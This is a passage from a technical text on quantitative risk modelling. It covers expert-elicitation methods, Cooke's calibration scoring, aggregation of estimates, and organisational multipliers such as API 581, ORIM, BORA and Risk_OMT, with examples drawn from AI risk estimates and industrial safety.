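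In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates together and then estimate alone again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a modified Delphi process. For each quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. If an expert says 10 to 80 failures with 70 per cent confidence, the analyst can treat the limits as the 15th and 85th percentiles. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

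In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the experts also begin with private judgements, but then a facilitator helps them agree on a single distribution. The facilitator asks what an impartial observer would reasonably believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts do not have to share the same opinion. This method makes good use of evidence that only one expert had. However, it depends heavily on the facilitator, and a persuasive expert can influence the group far more than their knowledge justifies.

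In Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst tests experts on questions from their field to which the analyst knows the answers, and gives more weight to the experts who do well.

| Method | Contact between experts | Source of the final distribution | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Average or median of the last round | Not usual |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Average of the second round | Optional |
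| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator | Agreement within the group | Not usual |
| Classical Model | Not essential | Average weighted by test scores | Essential |

The simplest alternative to weighting experts by test scores is to give each of the n experts a weight of 1/n. *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a 2019 review, attributes this method to the Victorian statistician Francis Galton and describes later weighted averages as a more flexible version of it.

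### Cooke's scores

For each test question, an expert states a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the calibration score:

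calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s_k × ln(s_k/p_k))

Here N is the number of questions, s_k is the share of true answers that fell in band k, p_k is the share that should have, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, so a score near 1 is excellent.

For example, two experts might each answer ten questions. The cautious expert's four bands contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a score of 0.83. The more confident expert's bands contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, which gives a score of 0.014. Half of the true answers fell outside this expert's ranges, which should have contained nine in ten.

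Calibration alone would reward an expert who always gave uselessly wide ranges, so the information score measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is. For each question, it equals Σ p_k × ln(p_k/r_k), where r_k is the fraction of the plausible range that band k occupies. The analyst then averages the score over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 10, 30 and 70 scores 0.29, while one with quantiles of 25, 30 and 40 scores 1.46.

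An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If the cautious expert always gives ranges like 10, 30 and 70 and the confident one always gives ranges like 25, 30 and 40, the products are 0.243 and 0.020. The cautious expert gets 92 per cent of the weight, even though their information score is only a fifth of the confident expert's. The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, chosen to give the combined panel its best result on the test questions, and experts below it get no weight.

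Calibration usually dominates in practice because it varies much more. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those studies were statistically accurate.

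### Averaging estimates that span orders of magnitude

Suppose three experts put the rate of serious failures at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per organisation per year. The arithmetic mean is 0.037 and the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.01. Among 100 organisations, we would expect about four failures a year using the arithmetic mean and one using the geometric mean.

| Experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
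|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.3 | 0.104 | 0.014 |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert and hardly changes if the most optimistic expert's estimate falls tenfold. The geometric mean responds equally to proportional increases and decreases, but a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

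If the analyst believes that one of the three experts is right but has no idea which, each figure is equally likely to be correct, so the expected number of failures next year is the arithmetic mean of the three. The geometric mean is a reasonable summary of the panel's opinion, but using it as the failure rate largely ignores a one-in-three chance that the rate is 0.1.

With the arithmetic approach, the analyst can also keep the three opinions separate and use the organisation's record to update the weight on each. After ten years without a failure, the weight on the pessimist's opinion falls from 33 to 16 per cent and the mean rate falls from 0.037 to 0.021. After one failure in ten years, the weight instead rises to 79 per cent and the mean rate to 0.081. Alternatively, the analyst can use a single gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the three estimates, which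 has a shape of 0.69 and an exposure of 18.5 years. Its mean rate becomes 0.024 after ten years without a failure and 0.059 after one failure in ten years. The single distribution is simpler, but it responds less to a failure because it no longer contains three distinct opinions.

Real experts give ranges, and the common mistake is to average the limits of those ranges. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6. This is as narrow as each expert's own range, and both experts consider it very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead spreads the belief between 0 and 11. Bamber and colleagues, whose results Colson and Cooke reproduce, tested the averaging of limits on the 33 studies and rejected its statistical accuracy at the 5 per cent level in 18 of them.

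Even when only a single number is needed, it helps to combine experts' whole distributions rather than their point estimates. Cooke and colleagues describe a case in which 48 experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was quite close to 200. A few very high answers can greatly raise an average of medians. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that errors in expert point forecasts appear to include so many extreme values that adding more experts may not stabilise the average.

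The arithmetic mean of the three rates has the same weakness, so a careful analyst will recalculate it without each expert in turn. Leaving out the pessimist lowers the mean from 0.037 to 0.0055, and anyone who uses the estimate should know how much it depends on one expert.

### The dispute over performance weights

Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by test scores improves on weighting them equally. In an early comparison across 45 studies, Cooke and Goossens found that test-based weights did better in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison favoured test-based weights, because Cooke and Goossens judged each panel on the same questions and with the same formula used to set its weights.

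A proper test would use the questions that the experts were hired to answer, but the true answers rarely become known. Researchers instead set the weights on some of the test questions and judge the result on the others. Colson and Cooke review the first attempts. Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in 9, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, then no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

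Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, which gives them more influence over the prediction for that question. Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent, averaging over the possible splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions, and performance weights did better in 42.

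These are strong results, although the inventor of the method is an author of both papers. The researchers scored each weighting by multiplying calibration by information, and the advantage of performance weights came from information. On questions outside the training set, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5, so neither score is bad, but performance weights mostly made the ranges narrower without making them more reliable. A prior that is too narrow would change too little after later failures.

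The same data suggest that asking experts for distributions matters more than the choice of weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted combination of their distributions, and 1.65 times as large as using a performance-weighted combination. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining distributions, since errors with equal weights were about 13 per cent larger than with performance weights.

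Critics also say that the tests are too short. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, when a typical study has about ten questions. That is a good reason not to read much into small differences in weight, but ten questions are still enough to detect a very overconfident expert. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only half the time will miss at least three of ten questions 95 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent of the time for a well-calibrated expert.

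For a failure rate, a sensible compromise is to exclude experts who do very badly on the test, or sharply reduce their weight, and to weight the rest equally. Putting nearly all the weight on one expert is harder to justify unless that expert's score is very good. In the 49 studies, performance weights roughly doubled the combined score when the best expert's calibration was above 0.5, but improved it by only about 20 per cent when the best expert's calibration was below 0.5.

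### From test questions to events nobody has seen

Skill on one question seems to carry over to others in the same field. Cooke and colleagues checked this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones. They did not, and the researchers rejected luck at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion.

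Experts who do well on test questions may still be poor at estimating the probability of a kind of serious failure that has never occurred. Test questions need known answers, so they concern things that somebody has measured. An engineer may give excellent ranges for the number of pump failures at a refinery because they have watched pumps fail for twenty years, but that experience may be of little help in estimating the probability of an explosion that depends on an unfamiliar combination of faults.

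Brito and Dawson provide a rare check on judgements about failure itself. Before a series of Arctic missions by another robot submarine, the ISE Explorer, experts agreed on the probability that each repair would eliminate a known fault. These judgements lowered the estimated probability of losing the vehicle by between 11 and 24 per cent, depending on the mission. After comparing the judgements with what happened at sea, Brito and Dawson concluded that the experts' probability of successful repair was not enough on its own to predict whether a fault would return. The prediction also had to take into account how much work the repair required. This evidence comes from one vehicle, but it is a reason to be wary of accepting an expert's confidence that an organisation has fixed its problems.

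An analyst can choose test questions that are closer to the target, such as the number of less severe failures in the same industry or of serious failures in a neighbouring one. However, such questions also tend to resemble one another. If an unusually cold winter raises failures at every plant, an expert who did not foresee it will get all the questions about that winter wrong. Cooke's formula counts these as separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, it rejected up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5 per cent. Calleo also examined three social science studies and estimated that their 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The analyst should therefore spread the questions over different years, places and causes, even if this makes some of them less relevant.

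### Expert estimates about AI

The most detailed recent elicitation about AI risk comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could add to the annual losses from nine types of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part, and the panel worked on only one type, ransomware attacks on small businesses.

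The researchers divided the attack into ten factors, including the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts per group, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They asked experts to estimate each factor's value if criminals had an AI system that could solve problems up to the difficulty of a particular task in a standard set of hacking problems. Each expert did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which required about 50 sets of estimates. Under the IDEA protocol, each set contained a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value and a confidence level. The experts first made their estimates alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and then estimated again.

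To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a simulation. Each run picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions. This is the arithmetic approach with equal weights, and its advantage is that it never mixes one expert's number of attackers with another's chance of success. The researchers did not weight the experts by their answers to test questions.

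The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest this may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In the combined result, the mean loss was higher than the middle half of the simulated values. The same happened in the three-expert example, where a few high estimates account for most of the mean.

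Experts whose estimates were far from the group average did not always give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The group average could itself be wrong, so none of this shows who was right.

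For the other eight types of attack, the researchers used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, which may mean only that one model was giving five similar answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

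Experts on a panel can also share an error, which averaging their estimates will not remove. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Experts who made the same mistake in a failure-rate study might also underestimate the probability of failures that become more likely as AI systems become more capable.

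SaferAI's figures are about ransomware, which criminals could carry out with any sufficiently capable system, and the Forecasting Research Institute's finding is about what AI systems can do. Neither project estimated how often a particular AI company will have a serious failure. To get a generic rate for AI developers, an analyst would have to define a serious failure at a developer and ask a new panel how many such failures to expect in a stated number of developer-years or agent runs.

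## Adjusting the estimate with organisational indicators

To adjust a generic rate for a particular organisation, the analyst chooses factors that seem to affect its risk, such as staff competence, and finds indicators for each. The analyst then scores the indicators, weights the scores and converts the total into a multiplier. This conversion can affect the estimate more than all the earlier steps. Under API 581, the oil industry's inspection standard, two refineries with identical equipment can have estimated failure rates that differ by a factor of 100 because of their answers to a questionnaire.

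### The management factor in API 581

Cenosco's *RBI 581 Methodology* (2024) gives the formula for the management factor, one of the three terms in API 581's probability of failure:

management factor = 10^(−0.02 × score + 1)

The score is a percentage of the 1,000 points available on the questionnaire.

| Points | Score | Management factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 250 | 25% | 3.2 |
| 500 | 50% | 1 |
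| 750 | 75% | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 |

An extra 150 points halves the estimated failure rate, whatever the site's starting score. According to the software company ReliaSoft, the questionnaire has 101 questions of 13 types, on subjects that include maintenance, inspection, training and plant management. The average question is therefore worth about ten points, enough to change the rate by 5 per cent. Qualified auditors usually answer the questions, but a user of ReliaSoft's program who cannot or does not want to audit a site can assume a score of 500, which gives a factor of 1. This assumption is fair only if sites without an audit are no worse than average. An insurer comparing companies might reasonably assume a lower score for a company that refused an audit.

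The formula also gives a factor of 1 to the middle of the scale, but the typical site may score higher or lower. If the average site scored 600, its factor would be 0.63, and the method would predict 37 per cent fewer failures than the industry had. Even an average of exactly 500 leaves a small error, because low scores raise the factor by more than high scores lower it. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the average factor is 1.11. The analyst can correct both errors by scoring a sample of organisations from the reference class and dividing every factor by the sample's average factor, weighted by exposure, so that the predicted failures for the class add up to the number observed.

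### What could justify a hundredfold range

Cenosco gives no data to support the range from 0.1 to 10, and the round, symmetrical limits suggest that they were set by judgement. The standard's history supports this reading. *Examining the Latest Changes to API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (Kaley, 2016) describes an industry project that began in 1993 to give inspectors and plant engineers simplified methods for estimating risk, rather than to write a comprehensive reference on quantitative risk assessment. *3rd Edition of the API 581 RBI Standard and Application* (Topalis, Smialkowski and Cornic) reports that the industry also found the standard's old table of damage factors for thinning metal difficult to defend, partly because nobody had documented how its values were smoothed. The 2016 edition replaced that table for most equipment.

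The standard's long use is also weak evidence for the range. Kaley (2025), in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*, credits risk-based inspection with greatly reducing leaks over 30 years, although she now wants the industry to replace API 581 with a fully quantitative method. But the management factor is the same for every component at a site, so it cancels out when engineers rank the components by risk. Inspections fall due when the calculated risk reaches a target, so the factor does affect their timing. A site with a wrong factor would inspect its equipment too early or too late, but in roughly the right order. When companies are compared, a wrong factor could put them in the wrong order, because it may be the only term that differs between them.

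Data on the causes of failures can help set the limits. Ghosh and Apostolakis review several ways of including management in nuclear risk models in *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. One of them, the omega factor, divides a component's failure rate into a part due to inherent failures and a part due to poor organisation. In ten years of reports on one type of pump at several nuclear plants, organisational weaknesses such as poor procedures or training accounted for 75 per cent of the events.

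If that share applied to a whole industry, removing every organisational failure would lower the failure rate to 0.25 of the average. A multiplier of 0.1 would be possible only if organisational weaknesses caused at least 90 per cent of failures. For a multiplier of 10, organisational failures would have to become 13 times as frequent while inherent failures stayed constant. These figures come from one kind of pump, and investigators may disagree about which failures to blame on the organisation, but an analyst could repeat the calculation with incident reports from the relevant industry.

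The full range also matters less if few organisations come near its ends. Under the normal distribution above, 95 per cent of sites would have factors between 0.41 and 2.5. An analyst without cause data or a sample of scores could start with a range of about 1/3 to 3, which is easier to defend than the full range. A score of 75 per cent would then give a multiplier of 0.58 instead of 0.32.

### Factors and indicators in ORIM

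The Norwegian offshore industry has tried to connect management more closely to the causes of accidents. *PK8200* (Vatn, 2024), course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes three models that researchers developed for this purpose. The earliest, the Organizational Risk Influence Model (ORIM), comes from *A framework for the establishment of organizational risk indicators* (Øien, 2001). Operators typically updated an installation's full risk analysis only every five years, and Øien wanted indicators that would track the risk between updates.

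The analyst begins with the existing risk analysis and looks for parameters that have a large effect on total risk and are likely to change before the next update. The frequency of gas leaks is an example. The analyst then lists the factors that influence each parameter and finds measurable indicators for each factor. For competence, Vatn suggests the number of certificates that staff hold and their years in the department. Every three months, the analyst collects the indicators, combines them into a weighted sum for each factor and recalculates the parameter:

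λ = λ₀ × exp(β₀ + β₁ × RIF₁ + β₂ × RIF₂ + …)

Here λ₀ is the industry average, each RIF is the value of a risk influencing factor, and the β terms are regression coefficients. API 581's management factor has the same form, with a single factor, β₀ = 2.30 and β₁ = −0.046 per percentage point.

The constant β₀ keeps the multiplier at 1 for a typical installation. ORIM's factors range from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Suppose the coefficients are −0.4 for competence and −0.2 for planning, and a typical installation scores 3 on both. Then β₀ must be 1.8. Without the constant, the typical installation would get a multiplier of exp(−1.8) = 0.17. With it, an installation that scores 2 for competence and 4 for planning gets exp(1.8 − 0.8 − 0.8) = 1.22.

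Correlated indicators cause a less obvious error. Suppose organisations with training hours one standard deviation below average have 1.5 times the usual failure rate, and the same is true of organisations with unusually few certified staff. An analyst who treats the two as independent will give an organisation that is one standard deviation worse on both a multiplier of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. But organisations that train their staff less also tend to have fewer certified staff, so the second indicator mostly repeats the first. In ORIM's formula, if the correlation between the indicators is ρ, the correct multiplier is:

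1.5^(2/(1 + ρ))

At a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.57. The analyst will often not know the correlation, and it is then safer to average the indicators that measure the same factor and give that factor a single weight. Overlapping questions cannot push a score on API 581's questionnaire outside its range, but a subject with many questions still gets more weight than it would with few. The same caution applies to signs of poor management that the analyst has already used to choose the reference class, which the FAA's similarity criteria allow.

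The industry did not adopt ORIM. According to Vatn, one weakness was that it did not explain the causes of failure. The risk analysis still contained a single number for gas leaks, so a multiplier could raise that number without showing which task was likely to go wrong.

### Barriers and single errors in BORA

Reviews of gas leaks showed that many came from maintenance work. Researchers in the BORA project (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis) therefore modelled the individual errors that a maintenance crew could make and the barriers, such as inspections and shutdown systems, that should stop an error from becoming an accident.

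Zhen, Vinnem and colleagues summarise the procedure in *Quantitative risk modelling of maintenance work on major offshore process equipment* before proposing their own version. The analyst sets out how a leak could happen and how each barrier could fail, then assigns an industry-average probability to each failure. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of the factors that influence each failure, weights and scores them, and recalculates the platform's leak frequency.

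Zhen and colleagues score each factor from A, the best standard in the industry, through C, the average, to F, the worst practice. Experts estimate the lowest and highest plausible probabilities of the failure. Dividing these by the average gives the values for A and F, while C is always 1. The platform's probability is then:

platform probability = industry average × Σ (weight × value of grade)

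In their illustration, they set A to 0.1 and F to 10, the same limits as in API 581, and interpolate linearly between the grades whose values they have fixed. When a parameter varies by more than a factor of ten, Vatn recommends geometric interpolation, in which each step multiplies the value by a constant.

| Grade | Straight-line value | Geometric value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.32 |
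| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2.2 |
| E | 7 | 4.6 |
| F | 10 | 10 |

In Zhen and colleagues' scale, D means slightly worse than the industry average, so quadrupling the probability of failure for a D seems hard to justify. Linear interpolation also moves the industry's average multiplier well away from 1. If half the platforms got a B on every factor and half got a D, the average would be 2.3, and the model would predict more than twice as many failures as the industry has. Geometric interpolation reduces this average to 1.2, which still needs rescaling.

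Multiplication can also produce probabilities above 1. If a check misses 20 per cent of errors on a typical platform, an E on the straight-line scale gives 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The analyst can avoid this by multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the probability. In this example, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.75, which is a probability of 64 per cent. The two methods give almost the same result when the probability is small. Multiplying a probability of 0.001 by ten gives 0.0100, while multiplying its odds by ten gives a probability of 0.0099. A rate per year can exceed 1, so the analyst can multiply it directly, provided that the conversion to a probability comes afterwards.

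### Where the weights come from

An analyst with enough failure data could estimate the weights by regression, but in practice they usually come from experts. Zhen and colleagues ask experts to compare the factors in pairs on a scale from 1, for equal importance, to 9. If an expert considers competence twice as important as supervision, and supervision twice as important as documentation, then competence should be four times as important as documentation. The weights are then 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the expert instead rates competence and documentation as equally important, the answers contradict one another. The method measures this with a consistency ratio, here 0.21. The expert must revise any set of answers with a ratio above 0.1, though answers that meet this limit may still be wrong.

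Zhen and colleagues also weight the experts by job, education, length of service and age. An expert over 60 gets five points for age, and one under 30 gets one point. This is hard to reconcile with Cooke's finding that status does not correlate with forecasting skill, and test questions seem a better basis for the weights.

The analyst must also decide whether good grades should compensate for bad ones. They do in a weighted average, but much less in Humphreys' method for common-cause failures, which *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) applies to nuclear control systems. The method estimates the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its duplicates. The analyst grades eight subjects from A (worst) to E (best), looks up the points for each grade and divides the total by 51,000.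 The beta factor is 0.001 if every grade is E and 0.3 if every grade is A.

The points roughly quadruple with each worse grade and the analyst adds them, so the worst grade largely determines the total. A single A (the worst grade) on the most heavily weighted subject, with Es (the best) on the other seven, raises the beta factor from 0.001 to 0.06. Averaging the grades before converting them to a factor would raise it only to about 0.003. Adding the points makes more sense if any one weakness can cause the failure on its own. Averaging suits factors that can make up for one another, as when an experienced crew works from a poor manual.

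### Uncertain scores in Risk_OMT

Risk_OMT, the successor to BORA, arranges the factors in two levels and treats their true values as uncertain (Vatn, 2011). Management factors on the upper level, such as how managers organise tasks, influence working conditions on the lower level, such as time pressure. Only the working conditions directly change the probability of an error. The model covers mistakes of judgement, slips and deliberate violations separately because different conditions may cause them.

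A Bayesian network connects the levels. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each quantity's probability distribution depends on the quantities pointing to it. For example, an audit grade depends on the true condition but may differ from it, perhaps because the auditor visited in a good week.

Vatn divides a scale from 0 to 1 into six equal parts and assigns each grade the midpoint of its part, so A is 1/12, C is 5/12 and F is 11/12. The analyst describes each management factor with a beta distribution, starting from the Jeffreys prior, which the FAA also uses. An audit score s with error variance V then counts as s(1 − s)/V imaginary trials, of which a fraction s have bad results.

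Suppose an audit gives a D, which is 0.58. If the standard deviation of the audit's error is 0.1, the score counts as 24 trials, and the factor has a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.2, the score counts as 6 trials, and the factor's standard deviation is 0.17, which is a whole grade. The true condition could then easily be a C or an E.

Each working condition starts with a distribution centred on the management factor above it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 if the connection is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The analyst then updates this distribution with the condition's audit score. A good score for time pressure therefore counts for less if the managers who organise the tasks scored badly. Working conditions are also correlated through the management factor they share, which a flat list of factors leaves out.

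The analyst calculates the probability of an error for every combination of working conditions and averages the results, weighted by how likely each combination is. An organisation graded C on every indicator must still get the industry average, which is a multiplier of 1. The shorter formula in Vatn's later notes uses a single geometric curve from best practice to worst, and with limits of 0.1 and 10 it gives such an organisation a multiplier of 0.68. The analyst can prevent this by interpolating separately on each side of C.

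Risk_OMT also allows for bad conditions that make one another worse. When two or three chosen factors are all graded worse than C, each receives extra weight, which grows as their grades approach F. For example, if two factors each have a weight of 0.5 and their interaction has a weight of 0.2, two Es give a total of 0.85 instead of 0.75. Two Fs give 1.1, which is above the top of the scale, but Vatn accepts this as a cautious treatment of very bad organisations. An analyst who also accepts such totals should check that the resulting probabilities stay below 1.

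The four methods differ as follows.

| | API 581 | ORIM | BORA | Risk_OMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the scores adjust | All equipment at a site | Selected parameters of the risk analysis | Single errors and barrier failures | Probabilities of human error |
| Scale | 0 to 1,000 points | 1 to 5 | A to F | A to F, converted to 0–1 |
| Weights | Points for each question | Regression coefficients | Expert judgement | Weights, plus the strength of links between levels |
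| Bayesian network | No | No | No | Yes |

### The same scores in two models

Suppose a typical process plant has 0.04 serious failures a year, the generic rate used at the beginning. Half of them start with maintenance. The plant does 100 maintenance jobs a year, and the crew makes a dangerous error in 2 per cent of them. A colleague's check misses 10 per cent of these errors, and the shutdown system fails to contain 10 per cent of the resulting leaks. This gives 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 serious failures a year. The other half start with corrosion, which causes 0.2 leaks a year. The same shutdown system fails to contain 10 per cent of these, adding another 0.02.

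An auditor grades one plant D for competence, E for time pressure, B for corrosion inspection and C for testing the shutdown system. To adjust the plant's total rate, the analyst converts each grade to its value on the geometric scale from 0.1 to 10 and weights the four equally. The multiplier is (2.15 × 4.64 × 0.32 × 1)^(1/4) = 1.33, so the adjusted rate is 0.053 a year.

In the barrier-level model, each grade affects only the events it concerns. The analyst lets each event's value vary from 1/2.4 to 2.4 times its typical value. Straight Fs then multiply the total by 9.8 and straight As multiply it by 0.12, so the two models have almost the same overall range.

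| Event | Typical value | Relevant grades | Value at this plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a maintenance job | 0.02 | Competence D, time pressure E | 0.031 |
| Check misses the error | 0.10 | Competence D, time pressure E | 0.155 |
| Corrosion leaks per year | 0.20 | Corrosion inspection B | 0.129 |
| Shutdown system fails | 0.10 | Shutdown testing C | 0.100 |

The adjusted estimates are 0.048 serious failures a year from maintenance and 0.013 from corrosion, a total of 0.061. This is 14 per cent more than the whole-total estimate, mainly because hurried, inexperienced staff both make more errors and miss more of them.

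The difference is larger when the same four grades are distributed differently. The whole-total multiplier is 1.33 for all three plants below, but the barrier-level estimates range from 0.040 to 0.071.

| Competence | Time pressure | Corrosion inspection | Shutdown testing | Whole-total rate | Barrier-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | E | B | C | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| B | C | D | E | 0.053 | 0.071 |
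| C | D | E | B | 0.053 | 0.040 |

The plant that neglects its shutdown system has the highest rate because that system is the last protection against both kinds of leak. The analyst could reflect this by changing the weights in the whole-total model, but would need something like the barrier-level model to work out the new weights.

The barrier-level model is easy to misuse, however, because the range for a single barrier has to be much narrower than a plausible range for the whole organisation. If the analyst let every event's probability vary from 0.1 to 10 times its typical value, the first plant's rate would rise from 0.061 to 0.21, and a grade of F throughout would multiply the total by 550. The model also requires a typical probability for every event. An outsider assessing an AI developer would rarely know how often its internal checks miss a problem, and may have to apply a single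 multiplier to the total instead.

### Uncertainty in the multiplier

A multiplier of 1.5 is less exact than it looks, because another auditor or another set of weights could have produced 1 or 2. Zhen and colleagues let experts give a range, such as between 2 and 7 and most likely between 5 and 6, instead of a single grade. But they reduce the combined range to one number before adjusting the probability, so the final estimate no longer shows how unsure the experts were.

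Averaging too early can also make the estimate too low. Suppose two barriers each fail 2 per cent of the time if maintenance is good and 18 per cent of the time if it is bad, and the analyst considers both conditions equally likely. Each barrier then fails 10 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying these averages gives a 1 per cent chance that both fail. But maintenance is either good for both or bad for both, so the correct figure is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or 1.6 per cent.

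Vatn warns that the practical version of Risk_OMT has this fault. A single network covering the whole risk analysis needed too much memory and computing time, so the researchers averaged each error probability separately before putting it into the rest of the model. Ghosh and Apostolakis give a real example of failures with a shared cause. In 1999, a reactor briefly lost all four emergency diesel generators because a switch was in the wrong position on each. They also report a preliminary case study with the work process analysis model, in which accounting for organisational links between failures doubled the estimated frequency of core damage. Experts supplied the weights of the organisational factors, so the doubling shows how sensitive the calculation is to such links but does not measure their real effect.

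Risk_OMT includes a simple adjustment for two errors with a common cause. The analyst starts with a baseline probability that one error follows another and adjusts it for the circumstances. If the baseline is 0.05, using the same crew for both tasks raises the probability to 0.15, and using different crews lowers it to 0.017. Vatn chose weaker effects than those in the literature, which mostly concerns people responding to an accident already under way.

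For a whole-total multiplier, the analyst should include the uncertainty in the prior for the organisation's failure rate. If the generic rate has a gamma distribution with shape a, and the multiplier is independent of it with a standard deviation of c times its mean, a gamma distribution with the correct mean and variance has the shape:

new shape = 1/((1 + 1/a) × (1 + c²) − 1)

In the opening example, the prior had a shape of 1.5, an exposure of 25 years and a mean of 0.06 failures a year, and the analyst treated the multiplier of 1.5 as exact. Suppose the analyst instead thinks the multiplier probably lies between 0.5 and 3.2, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Then c is 0.6, the shape falls to 0.79 and the exposure falls to 13 years, while the mean stays at 0.06. One failure in three years now raises the estimate to 0.111 a year instead of 0.089, and three years without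 a failure lower it to 0.049 instead of 0.054.

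## Whether organisational indicators predict serious failure

All these scoring methods produce a multiplier, whether or not organisations with bad grades fail more often. In *Evaluating safety-critical organizations*, a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Reiman and Oedewald (2009) found that the industry and its regulators had no systematic understanding of which evaluation methods were valid.

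To base a multiplier on data, an analyst needs two numbers for each sign of poor management:

multiplier = share of failures with the sign / share of all exposure with the sign

This is Bayes' theorem rearranged. Suppose maintenance was overdue at 60 per cent of the plants that had serious failures, but at only 20 per cent of all plants. Plants with overdue maintenance then fail three times as often as the average plant. If maintenance were also overdue at 60 per cent of all plants, the multiplier would be 1 and overdue maintenance would not help predict failure. Accident investigations provide the first percentage, but estimating the second also requires examining plants that have not had serious failures.

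### Audits of process plants

Williams and Hurst (1992) came close to a blind test in *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness*. Before seeing either company's safety data, they audited two companies that stored chlorine in bulk and operated practically identical plants. Their questionnaire covered 12 topics and could produce a management factor between 0.1 and 100, although about 50 earlier audits had produced only values from 0.5 to 8. Company A got 0.9 and Company B got 1.7, so they predicted that B's risk was 1.9 times A's.

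The companies then released their rates of reportable injuries per 1,000 employees.

| Period | Company A | Company B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1986 to March 1987 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| April 1987 to March 1988 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| January to March 1991 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 1.4 |

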